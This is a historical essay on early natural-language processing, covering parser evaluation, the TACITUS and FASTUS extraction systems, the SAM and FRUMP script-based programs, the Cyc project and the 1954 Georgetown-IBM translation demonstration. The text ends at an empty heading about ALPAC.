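Portability depended on where a system's builders had put the knowledge of its subject. Woods tested this by applying the method from his airline system to a database he had never meant for answering questions, the transition network of his own parser. Users could ask how many arrows left a particular state. He then used the method for LUNAR. The general technique and the English grammar could carry over, but Moerdler points out that someone had to write new rules for meaning each time.

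PLANES was never moved to another database. Tennant thought that a version for a new one could reuse little more than the parser, the spelling corrector and the parts that recognised dates and numbers. Some subjects would have required a different design. PLANES interpreted a question as an unordered collection of phrases, which was usually harmless with aircraft records, since a plane can have flights but flights cannot have a plane. In a database of lawsuits, it could not have distinguished "Mary sued Susan" from "Susan sued Mary".

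A database's subject matter also affects the kind of English people use. LUNAR's users often asked questions with relative clauses, such as "rocks that contain titanium", but PLANES users rarely did. A program that handled these clauses badly could therefore fail often with LUNAR's users, while PLANES users would hardly notice the weakness.

Larry Harris's ROBOT, which the Artificial Intelligence Corporation sold as INTELLECT, was much easier to adapt to a new subject. According to Moerdler, this took about a week on average. The system automatically built an index showing where each value occurred in the database. If "Chicago" appeared in a column of cities, the program could recognise it as a city without anyone writing a dictionary entry. This saved a lot of labour, but the index did not supply facts missing from the database, such as that computer graphics is about computers. Moerdler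 notes that INTELLECT translated each question directly into a query and did not address conceptual completeness.

ROBOT was running in 12 commercial applications by 1979, which is evidence of demand but not of how many questions it answered correctly. A database system that failed on a third of its questions, as TQA did, could still be worth having if users knew the data, could try again and would otherwise have had to wait for a programmer.

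## Measurements on ordinary text and the turn to statistics

When TQA rejected a question, a planner in White Plains could reword it or telephone the developers. A program that reads news reports gets no such help, because reporters write for people. Around 1990, researchers began to score programs systematically on text that nobody had chosen or adjusted to suit the programs.

### Thirty-five sentences from the news

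By then, several groups had written parsers meant to cover English in general. Ezra Black writes in *Evaluation of Broad-Coverage Natural-Language Parsers* that hardly anyone had tested such parsers objectively before 1991, so even a parser's author had no real idea how accurate it was.

*Development and Evaluation of a Broad-Coverage Probabilistic Grammar of English-Language Computer Manuals*, by Black, Lafferty and Roukos, describes an early check that Black had made with two colleagues at IBM. In the summer of 1990, they picked 35 sentences at random from several million words of Associated Press news and ran them through four leading parsers. No sentence was longer than 13 words, which is short for news. They also marked leniently, requiring a parse only to find the obvious phrases and clauses and get the parts of speech roughly right.

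The best parser was right on 60% of the sentences, and each of the others on less than 40%. With so few sentences, the 60% could easily be 15 points too high or too low, but it is still a poor result, because the sentences were short and the marking was generous. The report does not name the parsers, because at least one of the parties had insisted that nobody publish the results.

### Agreeing on a right answer

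A larger test needed a standard of correctness, and grammarians did not have one. In *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars* (1991), Black, Abney and colleagues compared nine grammars by having each grammar's developers write out their ideal analysis of three ordinary sentences. One was "The famed Yankee Clipper, now retired, has been assisting as a batting coach." The only phrases that appeared in all nine analyses were "a batting coach" and "as a batting coach".

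Much of the disagreement was about conventions, such as whether a comma counts as a separate unit. The group therefore agreed to delete the disputed items, ignore the names of phrases and compare only where phrases begin and end. The standard would come from a "treebank", a collection of sentences whose structure people have marked by hand. Here is one of the group's examples, "the prospect of cutting back spending":

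```
Treebank:  [[the prospect] [of [cutting back spending]]]
Parser:    [the [prospect [of [[cutting back] spending]]]]
```

The treebank has four phrases, counting the whole, and the parser has five, three of which match the treebank's. The parser therefore found three of the four correct phrases (its recall), and three of its five phrases are correct (its precision). It also made one "crossing" error. Its phrase "prospect of cutting back spending" overlaps the treebank's "the prospect", but neither contains the other, so they cannot both belong to one tree.

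This let researchers compare parsers that followed different theories, but the measure was coarse. A parser that only put one pair of brackets around each sentence would never make a crossing error, although its recall would be very low. Black, who had helped design the procedure, later complained that it ignored most of the information in a parse.

### A grammar for computer manuals

For their own grammar, Black, Lafferty and Roukos chose computer manuals, which are narrower than news but far more varied than questions about moon rocks. At first they used only sentences of 7 to 17 words made up of the 3,000 most common words. A team at Lancaster University marked about 35,000 sentences by hand. The grammarian could study most of these but never saw the ones kept for testing.

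The grammarian wrote rules meant to include the right analysis among those they allowed, and a statistical program learned from the marked sentences which analysis to prefer. In a test on 1,105 new sentences, the right analysis was among the candidates 95% of the time, and the program ranked it first 75% of the time. In a second test on 935 sentences, the figures were 96% and 73%.

So the rules usually produced the right analysis, and most errors came from choosing the wrong one. A 12-word sentence had about 34 possible analyses and a 17-word sentence about 144, the kind of growth Church and Patil had calculated. SHRDLU could choose by checking its stored facts about the blocks, but a program reading a computer manual has no such facts about the user's computer.

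The grammarian supplied some knowledge of the subject by sorting words into categories such as "part of a screen". These categories helped the program work out that in "Enter the name of the system you want to connect to", the user connects to the system, not to the name. Over the whole test, however, they raised the share of correct first choices only from 73% to 75%.

### Choosing a reading by counting

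Two commands in Magerman's *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (1994) show how a program can choose without facts about the subject. "Print the file in the buffer" and "Print the file on the printer" look alike, but "in the buffer" describes the file, while "on the printer" goes with the verb and tells the computer where to print. A hand-written system would need to know something about buffers and printers. A statistical parser can instead count how people marked similar sentences. Suppose the treebank contains these cases, with numbers invented for illustration:

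| Context | Cases | Phrase goes with "print" | Phrase goes with the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| print … on … | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| print … in … | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| print … in colour | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The estimated probability of a choice is the number of times people made it in that context, divided by the number of times the context occurred. For "on", the probability that the phrase goes with "print" is 45/50, or 0.9. For "in", the probability that it goes with the noun is 28/40, or 0.7. The parser therefore gets both commands right.

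It would get "Print the file in colour" wrong if it looked only at the verb and the preposition, because these give the correct reading a probability of just 12/40, or 0.3. If it also looks at "colour", the probability rises to 6/6, or 1. But six cases are not many, and most combinations of three words never occur in the treebank at all. The usual remedy is to mix the specific estimate with the general one. If the specific estimate gets a weight of 0.8, the result is:

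```
0.8 × 1  +  0.2 × 0.3  =  0.86
```

If "buffer" never occurs in the treebank, the parser can fall back on the general figure for "in". Each possible tree for a sentence involves many such choices, and the parser multiplies their probabilities and picks the tree with the highest product. It can therefore compare whole readings when none is certain, which SHRDLU's parser could not do. The counts replace some of the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need, but only where the treebank contains enough similar cases.

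### A parser without a grammarian

David Magerman's parser, SPATTER, had no hand-written grammar. It learned from 30,800 marked sentences from the IBM manuals, using simple questions about neighbouring words and phrases, such as "What is the word to the left?" A learning procedure selected the questions and their order.

In *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing*, Magerman compared SPATTER with IBM's grammar on the same 1,473 new sentences. SPATTER parsed 76% of them without a crossing error, while IBM's grammar managed 69%, although the grammarian had spent most of a decade on his rules. The AI researcher Richard Sutton later based a general argument on cases like this.

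Both parsers used statistics to choose between readings, so the comparison tests whether a person needed to write the rules, not whether statistics beat pure rules. For this kind of text, with this many marked sentences, hand-written rules were unnecessary. Building the treebank took a lot of skilled labour, but marking a sentence is easier than writing a rule that works on unseen sentences.

Magerman's thesis, which reports a slightly higher score of 78%, also shows how lenient the measure was. Only about 35% of SPATTER's parses matched the human ones exactly, or just under half when part-of-speech errors were ignored. Magerman had hoped to prove that a parser could do without linguists, but admitted that he had not. He concluded that people are good at spotting which clues matter in a sentence but much worse at deciding how to apply them. He suggested that linguists should supply the clues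 and that statistical methods should determine how much weight each one gets.

SPATTER also worked on ordinary newspaper text. On *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to 40 words, its precision and recall were both 86%, and it produced a complete parse for every sentence.

### TACITUS and the dynamite

Magerman wrote that nobody had yet shown that an accurate general parser would improve a practical system. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) tested practical systems directly. A US Navy research centre sponsored the early ones, beginning in 1987. *The TACITUS System*, by Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, describes the 1989 and 1991 tests from the point of view of the team at SRI International, a research institute in California.

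The 1989 test used naval messages full of jargon, spelling mistakes and sentence fragments. Nine groups received 105 messages to practise on and then ran their systems on new ones. In 1991, fifteen groups worked on news reports about terrorism in Latin America, with 1,300 for practice and 100 unseen ones for the final test. For each attack, a system had to fill in a form with details such as the attackers, the victims, the place and the date. Many reports described several attacks, and some described none. The scores were again recall and precision, calculated on form entries instead of phrases.

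SRI entered TACITUS, a system that tried to understand each sentence fully. It had a broad grammar, a dictionary of about 12,000 entries and about 550 hand-written rules about the world. TACITUS interpreted a sentence by looking for the best explanation of why it would be true. It gave each assumption a penalty and chose the explanation with the lowest total.

One report stated that a cargo train "was derailed before dawn today after hitting a dynamite charge", and that an inspector "died in the explosion". It had not mentioned any explosion before that. TACITUS worked out what had happened as follows:

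1. Dynamite is an explosive, so a dynamite charge is an object made of explosive, which is a bomb.
2. Hitting a bomb causes an explosion, and explosions cause damage.
3. Derailing is a kind of damage. The cheapest explanation is that it is the damage the explosion caused.
4. "The explosion" in the second sentence is the one that TACITUS has just inferred. Otherwise there would be two bombings.

Critics had said language programs lacked this sort of background reasoning. TACITUS could do it, but only where someone had written the rules. When a report went beyond those rules, the system tended to merge different people or events because it had no facts to show they were different.

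TACITUS often failed at parsing, before it reached the reasoning stage. Hobbs and colleagues checked 131 sentences from the first 20 test reports and found that it parsed 33% of them completely correctly and another 23% with three errors or fewer. Its grammar lacked some very ordinary constructions, such as "sooner or later" and "no longer". When it could not parse a whole sentence, it combined the best fragments it could find, which saved much of the content.

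On the 100 unseen reports, TACITUS had a recall of 25% and a precision of 48%, the highest precision of any system in the test. (A later SRI paper gives 24% and 40%.) Its recall was 37% on 100 of the practice reports, so a score on familiar text would have overstated its recall on new text.

One of the most effective parts of SRI's TACITUS system was a simple statistical filter, which used short sequences of words to predict whether a sentence was relevant. In the first 20 reports, the filter kept a fifth of the sentences, including 42 of the 51 relevant ones. SRI needed the filter because full analysis was slow. Even with filtering, TACITUS took 36 hours to process 100 reports.

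### FASTUS and the virtue of ignoring things

At the end of 1991, the SRI group began to build FASTUS as a preprocessor for TACITUS. It did so well that they entered it alone in the 1992 test. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues, in *FASTUS*, explain how it worked:

1. It looked for trigger words, such as "hostage", and skipped sentences without any.
2. It divided the remaining sentences into small groups, such as "the newly elected president" or a verb with its auxiliaries. It did not try to work out how most of the groups fitted together.
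3. It compared the sequence of groups with 95 patterns.
4. It merged pieces of information that seemed to concern the same attack.

One sentence in the news was "Guerrillas attacked Merino's home in San Salvador 5 days ago with explosives." It fits this pattern, put here into plain words:

```
<attacker> attacked <victim>'s <property> in <place> <date> with <weapon>
```

FASTUS could copy most of the form directly from the sentence. A parser has to determine whether "with explosives" describes the attack or the home, but the FASTUS pattern fixed the answer in advance. FASTUS ignored any text that no pattern matched.

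| | TACITUS, 1991 | FASTUS, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 25% | 44% |
| Precision | 48% | 55% |
| Time for 100 reports | 36 hours | under 12 minutes |

The two tests used different reports, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but FASTUS was about 180 times faster. Speed also mattered for accuracy, because it affected how quickly changes could be tested. Trying out a change on all 1,300 practice reports would have taken more than 19 days with TACITUS, but only a few hours with FASTUS. FASTUS's recall on a set of unseen reports rose from 8% on 6 May 1992 to 44% by 1 June, after more than three weeks of corrections.

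Only General Electric's system did significantly better in 1992, with a recall of 62% and a precision of 53%, after more than five years of development. Appelt, Hobbs and colleagues concluded in a 1993 paper, also called *FASTUS*, that it had been wrong to treat the task as a traditional problem in computational linguistics. Most of TACITUS's processing had gone into text that had no bearing on the form.

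FASTUS made mistakes that no human reader would make. In one report, the attorney general's driver escaped unhurt from a bombing, and the home of Merino, the vice president-elect, was attacked. FASTUS merged the two and identified Merino as the driver. It had a rule that a vice president-elect cannot be a driver, but the rule did not check the table where Merino's title was stored. The same report said that the attorney general "was traveling with two bodyguards. One of them was injured." FASTUS linked "them" to the police, although its method for pronouns had worked in every relevant case in the first 200 practice reports.

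FASTUS used hand-written patterns, so its success is evidence for shallow analysis but not for learning from data. SPATTER is evidence for learning, but it still built a full parse tree for each sentence. Statistical systems of the later 1990s often combined the two approaches by learning shallow patterns from annotated text.

The patterns were also specific to their subject, so SRI had to write new ones when the 1993 test switched to business news about joint ventures. The part that found noun groups and verb groups could stay largely unchanged. FASTUS achieved 34% recall and 56% precision on that test, according to a later account by Hobbs and colleagues. For comparison, people who fill in such forms independently agree on about 65–80% of the entries.

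### Questions about flights

From 1990 to 1994, the American defence research agency also ran a series of tests called ATIS (Air Travel Information System). Volunteers planned trips by speaking to a computer, and the answers came from a database of flights and fares. Each group ran its system on new questions, and a scoring program compared the data the system retrieved with a reference answer. The organisers scored speech recognition separately, and also tested systems on typed transcripts to see how well they handled the language alone.

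In the early rounds, even the best systems failed on a quarter or more of the transcribed questions. By the last round, in December 1994, the best failed on fewer than one in ten. That was far better than PLANES or TQA had done with their users, even though the questions were spontaneous, with false starts and broken grammar.

The successful methods were mostly shallow. Carnegie Mellon University's Phoenix, one of the leading systems, used hand-written patterns to recognize phrases such as "from Boston" and "on Tuesday morning". It put each phrase into a slot, such as departure city or date, and skipped words that fitted nowhere. AT&T and BBN built systems that learned to fill such slots from labelled questions. PLANES had also picked out phrases without working out the structure of the whole sentence. One important difference was that the ATIS groups shared thousands of recorded questions,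 so they could find out before the test how people actually asked about flights.

The good results measured how well the systems covered one subject. The scoring, like that of the LUNAR demonstration, left out questions that the database could not answer, although real users ask many of them. Slots for departure city and fare are useless for a database of lawsuits, so a new subject required new patterns or a new collection of marked questions. Flights also suit this method unusually well, because "from" and "to" identify the origin and destination whatever the word order.

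### Whether the field changed the question

FASTUS beat TACITUS although it understood less, at least in the sense that Winograd or Raphael would have recognised. In the report about the attorney general, a politician attributed the attack to the victim's threat to take measures against urban terrorists, but the form had no place for a motive. A system could therefore get full marks without representing why anyone had done anything, whereas SHRDLU had been most impressive when it answered "why" questions.

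Hobbs and colleagues at SRI called FASTUS an information extraction system and said it did not understand text. Only about 10% of the text in the reports on terrorism was relevant to the task, the answers went into a simple, fixed form, and the system could ignore the writer's goals. The group was proud of the engineering but warned that "the whole host of linguistic problems that were bypassed are still out there". In their view, competitive tests force everyone to work on the easiest problems first.

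A related complaint is that the field stopped trying to explain language. Popescu-Belis quotes a remark attributed to a team leader in the 1980s that "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves". He finds it hard to see any analogy between human linguistic ability and a model that stores how often sequences of words occur. In his account, the science and the technology of language steadily diverged, and progress in the technology has done little to explain how people process language. However, Millière describes a statistical method from the late 1980s that represented words by the contexts they appeared in, and two of its creators argued that it showed how children could learn so many words from limited experience.

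The complaint is right about what the tests rewarded. Higher scores on filling in forms about terrorism were not evidence of progress in understanding motives, and a group that spent a year on motives would have fallen behind on the tests. But the older programs had not solved the bypassed problems for open text either. TACITUS could explain the derailed train, but it missed three-quarters of the entries it should have found.

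### What became of parsing

Parsers that learned from treebanks kept improving, and neural networks eventually raised precision and recall on the *Wall Street Journal* sentences to about 95%. By then, fewer systems needed a parser, because a neural language model can answer a question without being given a parse tree.

However, Millière reviews growing evidence that networks trained only on text can learn the nested grammatical structure of sentences, even from amounts of text comparable to what a child might encounter. Researchers test for this by giving a model carefully chosen sentences or by examining its internal activity. Engineers once had to build a parse tree before a program could do anything else, but researchers now often look for one inside a program that already works.

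## Attempts to add the missing knowledge: scripts and Cyc

Two groups spent years supplying the knowledge that Papert thought early programs lacked. Roger Schank and his students, first at Stanford and then at Yale, wrote down what usually happens in familiar situations. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense as a whole.

### A few acts behind many verbs

Schank first needed a form for storing the knowledge. DeJong's Yale thesis under Schank, *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (1979), shows why English words were unsuitable. In one example, John throws a knife at Mary. In another, he aims the knife and lets it fly. Both continue with blood gushing to the floor, and the reader has to infer that the knife hit her. A program with rules about particular words would need a separate rule for "throw", "let fly", and every other wording.

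Schank's answer was conceptual dependency, a notation that reduces verbs to about a dozen primitive acts. These are some of them:

| Act | What happens | Typical verbs |
|---|---|---|
| PTRANS | Something changes its location | go, fly |
| ATRANS | Possession or a similar relation passes to someone | give, take |
| MTRANS | Information passes to someone | tell, announce |
| PROPEL | Someone applies force to an object | push, throw |
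| INGEST | Someone takes something into the body | eat, drink |

Each act has slots for the people and things involved. "John gave Mary a book" becomes:

```
act:     ATRANS
actor:   John
object:  book
from:    John
to:      Mary
```

"Mary received a book from John" produces the same structure, so one rule, that the recipient of an ATRANS now has the object, covers both sentences and many others.

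Three of Schank's students at Stanford used the notation in a program called MARGIE. Winograd reports that when given "John killed Mary by choking Mary", the program produced the paraphrase "John strangled Mary." It also produced a longer one, in which Mary died because she was "unable to inhale some air", which happened because John grabbed her neck. A program that only swapped synonyms might have produced the first paraphrase, but the second required some knowledge of what choking does. From "John gave Mary some aspirin", MARGIE inferred that John believed Mary wanted an aspirin and that Mary was sick.

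These conclusions are plausible, but it is hard to measure how well such a program understands. Winograd pointed out that a translation is right or wrong, whereas MARGIE mainly changed its own stored structures. A researcher had to judge whether those structures were sensible.

MARGIE also had trouble selecting which conclusions to draw. It inferred everything it could from each sentence, then inferred more from the results, until the conclusions from two sentences met. For the knife, DeJong writes, the program might conclude that John no longer has it, that throwing it took energy, that John is therefore tired, and that he will soon go to sleep. None of this helps to explain the blood. Adding rules would produce more of these useless chains, leading to the combinatorial explosion Lighthill described.

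### What SAM knew about restaurants

Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed to store useful chains of inference ready-made. A script is a sequence of events that people expect in a familiar situation, together with the roles involved. A simple restaurant script looks like this:

```
enter → sit down → get a menu → order → eat → get the bill → pay → leave
```

The roles include a customer, a waiter and some food. The Yale group's program SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism, used scripts to fill in what a story left out. Here is a shortened version of one of its stories: "John went to a restaurant. He ordered lobster. He left a large tip." SAM's method works on it as follows:

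1. The first sentence becomes a PTRANS of John to a restaurant. This matches the start of the restaurant script, so the program activates the script and makes John the customer.
2. The second sentence matches the ordering event. The program fills in the events before it, so John sat down and got a menu. The food is now lobster.
3. The third sentence matches an event near the end. The program infers that the waiter brought the lobster and that John ate it, asked for the bill and paid.

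The story mentions neither eating nor paying, and neither does the eight-sentence version in Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?*. SAM still answered that John ate lobster, that the waiter brought it and that John paid the bill. It answered "So he could leave" when the user asked why John paid, and "Probably" when asked whether he enjoyed the lobster.

The script also helped SAM give the kind of answer people want. In the longer story, a hostess gives John the menu. A plain "no" to the question "Did the waiter give John a menu?" would be correct but unhelpful. SAM added that the hostess had given it to him. According to Lehnert, a customer in the script always gets a menu, but who brings it can vary. SAM therefore handled the question as one about who brought it.

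In another story, John goes to a restaurant, sits down, gets mad and leaves. SAM's retelling explained that no waiter had come to the table. The program could make this sensible guess because its script included a path on which a neglected customer walks out. A person could also guess that high prices had made John angry.

Scripts helped much less with unexpected events. Lehnert describes a story in which a waiter drops a hamburger on the floor and John then eats it. A reader concludes that John didn't know it had been dropped. To reach the same conclusion, a program would have to notice that eating the hamburger was odd and then find an assumption that explained it. Even noticing is difficult, because smoke is alarming when it comes from a restaurant wall but not when it comes from an open barbecue. Lehnert called these problems "far from resolved". They matter because people seldom tell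 stories about meals where everything went as usual.

In *Plans*, Schank and Abelson accepted that nobody could write a script for every possible story. They could imagine scripts for being stopped by the police for speeding, and even for hearing from a teacher that you will get a B. But people also cope with situations they have never met, so they thought a program would need more general knowledge of how people make plans, however many scripts it had.

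SAM was also far from practical. DeJong reports that it worked well with half a dozen scripts, but that the time it took to find the right script grew in proportion to the number of scripts. It could take a quarter of an hour to process a single paragraph, and it could not understand a story whose events departed from the script.

### FRUMP on the news wire

DeJong thought most earlier language programs could process few inputs beyond the examples they were built for. He complained that their developers then claimed a working system was "just a matter of adding more vocabulary items" and perhaps more knowledge. He considered the failure to extend these programs a theoretical problem and wrote FRUMP to solve it.

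FRUMP skimmed news stories using "sketchy scripts", each of which contained only the most important events in one kind of story. The script for demonstrations had six events: the demonstrators arrive, they march, the police arrive, the demonstrators make their views known to their target, they attack the target, and they attack the police. FRUMP looked for these events and ignored everything else, much as FASTUS would in 1992.

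The script also guided the reading of each sentence. "Syrian soldiers fired mortars" has the same structure as sentences about firing pots in a kiln or firing an employee. Once FRUMP had chosen its script for fighting between Israel and Syria, the script predicted acts of shooting, so the program interpreted "fired" as "shot". The script also predicted that the shooter would belong to one of the two sides or an ally. FRUMP relied on expectations about how news stories usually go, whereas SHRDLU had looked up facts.

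This allowed DeJong to connect FRUMP to the United Press International news wire and let it read stories that neither he nor the program had seen. FRUMP usually took less than 20 seconds for a story, while a new one arrived every five to seven minutes. It had 48 sketchy scripts and a vocabulary of about 1,100 words. On 5 April 1979, DeJong ran it for 24 hours:

| | Stories |
|---|---|
| Everything on the wire | 368 |
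| Actual news articles | 268 |
| Articles that a script could in principle describe | 121 |
| Articles for which FRUMP had the right script | 29 |
| Articles it understood correctly | 11 |

FRUMP therefore understood 3% of the stories on the wire, or 38% of those for which it had a script. DeJong said the day was unusual. Normally about half the stories suited scripts, and FRUMP understood between 8% and 12%. Tennant objected that DeJong's conference paper, which put the figure at about 10%, gave no examples of successes and failures, but DeJong's thesis gives plenty of both.

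One of FRUMP's failures was its summary of a news report from 26 March 1979. A bomb had exploded in the Old City of Jerusalem at about the time the leaders of Egypt and Israel were signing a peace treaty in Washington. FRUMP's summary was "Egypt and Israel have agreed to a treaty." It had a script for agreements but none for bombings, and it found an agreement in the first sentence. After DeJong's group added an explosion script and several words to its vocabulary, FRUMP processed the story again, and its new summary was that an explosion in Jerusalem had injured several people.

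Another report described how Arab states had pledged money to help Idi Amin, the president of Uganda, fight an invasion from Tanzania. The word "pledged" was not in FRUMP's dictionary, so the program chose the script for fighting and reversed the invasion, reporting that "Idi Amin has sent troops into Tanzania." Once the word was added, FRUMP chose the script for aid and correctly identified the donors and the recipient, though its summary treated the money as already given.

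These repairs support the view that FRUMP mainly lacked knowledge, and so does DeJong's analysis of the April run. He blamed missing vocabulary for 11 of the errors and complicated sentence structure for only two. He wrote that adding scripts and words "poses no theoretical problems", and expected another four or five thousand words to remove the largest obstacle. He had criticised other researchers for making a claim close to this one. He had better grounds for it, because FRUMP had worked on fresh text, but the repaired versions succeeded on stories the group had already seen. To find out whether knowledge was the main problem, DeJong would have had to enlarge the program in stages and test each version on a new day's news.

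The false alarms are a reason for doubt. In the April run, FRUMP classed as understood at least seven stories that were about something for which it had no script. It got 11 stories right and two more nearly right, so at least a third of its summaries described the wrong kind of event. Adding a script removes some of these errors, as the one for explosions did, but a passing remark can trigger the new script too. The thesis shows that FRUMP could choose among more scripts without slowing down much, but not that it would choose correctly.

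DeJong's examples also show how loosely the word "understood" could be applied. When the State Department announced that the United States was ready to resume diplomatic relations with Iraq, FRUMP reported that the two countries "have established diplomatic ties". DeJong presented this as a prime example of how the program activated a script, but did not mention that the ties had not yet been established. When the US surgeon general met Cuba's health minister, FRUMP reported that the United States had met with Cuba. DeJong called this summary superficial but adequate, because one planned use of FRUMP was to count friendly and hostile acts between countries to predict crises.

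### The half of the news that has no script

DeJong estimated that even with every script and word it could use, FRUMP would have handled only about half of the stories on the news wire. He described three kinds of stories that sketchy scripts could not handle.

Some stories have predictable events but an unpredictable main point. A script can list the steps by which a legislature debates a bill and votes on it, but not everything the bill might be about, which DeJong said could be anything from a defence treaty to the number of rat hairs allowed in a jar of peanut butter. His partial remedy was a larger structure linking several scripts. If FRUMP had already processed a report that the president had signed a treaty, this structure could lead it to predict a vote on that treaty. This part of the program was still under development, and he had not worked out when FRUMP should stop looking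 for the next instalment of a story.

Human-interest stories were harder. DeJong reprinted one about Hero Zzyzzx, the last person in the telephone book of Madison, Wisconsin. Drunks and insomniacs called him at all hours, but he kept his number listed because young women sometimes called too. The story is easy to follow, but a script contains only what stories of one kind have in common, so it leaves out the unusual details that made this one worth printing.

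The third kind was argument, such as a New York Times editorial that urged transit workers to accept a contract, partly because a refusal would encourage other unions to demand more. FRUMP could have had a script for contract votes, but the editorial's reasoning drew on general ideas about fairness, responsibility and setting a bad example. DeJong added that the most convincing arguments are usually new, so nobody can store them in advance.

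More entries of the same kind would not have helped with these stories. Other kinds of written knowledge might have, because rules about motives or fairness could apply to many situations, as Schank and Abelson hoped. But someone would have had to write such rules and give the program a way to find the relevant ones.

### Cyc: writing down common sense

Lenat set out to write down the general knowledge itself. He began Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved it in the mid-1990s to a company, Cycorp. The name Cyc comes from "encyclopedia", but his staff concentrated on what encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows it, for example that people stop buying things when they die.

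They wrote this knowledge as assertions, which are statements in a formal logical language. Some are simple facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Others are rules with variables, so that one rule covers many cases. An example that Lenat used in the 1990s shows how Cyc could combine them. A user asks for a picture of a happy person, and one of the available captions is "A man watching his daughter take her first step". The caption does not mention happiness, but Cyc can connect the two:

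1. The man is the girl's father, and parents love their children.
2. A child's first step is a milestone.
3. People are happy when someone they love reaches a milestone.
4. The man is therefore probably happy, and the picture fits the request.

This chain involves love, childhood and happiness, which SIR's few relations did not cover, and each rule could serve in many other chains. The rules have exceptions; for example, some parents do not love their children. Cyc therefore treats most rules as true by default and can withdraw a conclusion if it finds a better argument against it.

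Lenat's group found that a single consistent collection of common sense was unworkable, because what is true depends on the setting. They divided the assertions into contexts called microtheories, each of which had to be consistent only internally. One context can include the assertion that vampires do not exist, while another, about Bram Stoker's novel, includes the assertion that Dracula is a vampire. Contexts can also shorten the search, because the program can skip irrelevant ones. However, the program needs a way to select the right contexts for a new sentence, and Dreyfus had doubted that anyone could write rules for judging relevance.

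In the mid-1980s, Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. He planned for people to enter knowledge by hand for about ten years. He expected that Cyc would then have enough knowledge to read ordinary text and add most of the rest itself, with people answering its questions.

*Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (Venkatasubramanian and Chakraborty, 2024) puts Cyc at more than 10 million rules, 40 times the original estimate, although the way of counting may have changed. Estimates of the labour range from over 1,000 to about 2,000 person-years, roughly three to six times the forecast. Besides adding knowledge, Cyc's developers had to write more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules for using particular kinds of it, because a general search through so many assertions was too slow.

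Cyc never became able to read text and add to its own knowledge without help. Twenty years into the project, Cycorp researchers described early work in which Cyc searched the web for missing facts to help the people entering knowledge. In 2023, the year he died, Lenat proposed combining Cyc with language models, which had learned from text in a way Cyc had not.

Cyc did find paying users. The Cleveland Clinic used it to turn medical researchers' questions into database queries, a pharmaceutical company used it to manage technical vocabulary, and Cycorp built a database on terrorism for the American government. These applications are evidence that a large body of written rules can be useful. But each dealt with a specific subject, and people added specialist knowledge for it, so they provide little evidence about whether Cyc could understand an arbitrary story.

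### Ignorance, form or a missing test

Cyc offered a good chance to decide between Papert's view and Dreyfus's. Its developers could have tested each year's version on the same set of outsiders' questions and counted the errors. They could also have counted the corrections that each batch of new rules needed. Cycorp published no such figures and kept most of Cyc's assertions private. In 2015 the AI researchers Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained and could do. Venkatasubramanian and Chakraborty credit Cyc with human-like understanding of language but give no test result to support the claim.

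Project Halo, an outside comparison in the early 2000s, gave three teams a few months to encode about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, then tested their systems on new exam questions. Cycorp's system came last, although it started with far more general knowledge than the others. This suggests that millions of existing assertions did not make a new subject easy to add, which is what portability requires. It does not show that the knowledge was useless, since common sense may not help much with chemistry.

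A defender of Cyc can still argue that even 10 million rules were too few. That may be true, but the argument weakens each time the required number rises, unless someone can say in advance how many rules would be enough and what the program should then be able to do. Lenat's original forecast did this, and it was wrong about how many rules Cyc would need, how much labour they would take and what the result would be.

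The case that the knowledge had the wrong form is strongest for scripts, because DeJong identified whole classes of news that they could not represent. It is less clear for Cyc, because a logical language can express a rule about second kites, along with its exceptions, and Cyc's contexts were a serious answer to the objection that common sense is not true everywhere. The difficulty was that people had to anticipate the rules, the contexts and often the methods of reasoning. Developers of a system that learns from text would still need a test that Cyc never had, one that measures whether mistakes become rarer on questions nobody has prepared the system for.

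## Official reviews and the builders' own accounts

Cycorp never published a general test of Cyc, so outsiders had to judge it largely by what its builders said. Funders had faced the same problem since the first translation programs. The funders' reviews and the builders' accounts help explain why the early programs stalled, but many of these reviewers and builders had money or a reputation at stake, and some gave their explanations only after they knew the outcome.

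### Six rules and sixty sentences

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated Russian sentences into English in front of journalists. IBM had prepared the demonstration with Leon Dostert of Georgetown University. The *New York Times* reported it on the front page the next day. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs what the program could do.

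It had a vocabulary of 250 stems and endings, six rules, and a little over sixty sentences to translate. Numbered tags on the dictionary entries determined which rule applied. The Russian word "o", for example, can mean "about" or "of", and the program chose between them like this:

1. The entry for "o" carried tag 141, which made the program go back and look for tag 241 or 242.
2. The word before it, "nauka" (science), carried tag 242.
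3. Tag 242 selected the second translation, so the program printed "science of".

The rules looked only at neighbouring words and chose between at most two translations. None of the sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. Most of the chemistry sentences followed a few patterns, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal", and Hutchins thinks the program could have translated many more like them if someone had added the words. But sentences such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech" depended on entries designed for the occasion, and newspapers preferred to quote those sentences.

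Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence", computers might be translating important kinds of text in several languages. He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported the same figure as his estimate for scientific and technical literature in general. He therefore expected 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary to need only about 17 times as many rules. But he was cautious about the demonstration itself, comparing it to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk and saying that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one.

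According to Hutchins, Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract money for research, and he succeeded. The CIA, working through the National Science Foundation, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and nearly $1.5 million after that. The enlarged team studied the demonstration's coding for a few months and then abandoned it. That decision is better evidence about scaling than anything in the newspapers, because building on the existing coding would have saved the team a lot of work if the method had been worth extending.

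### What ALPAC measured

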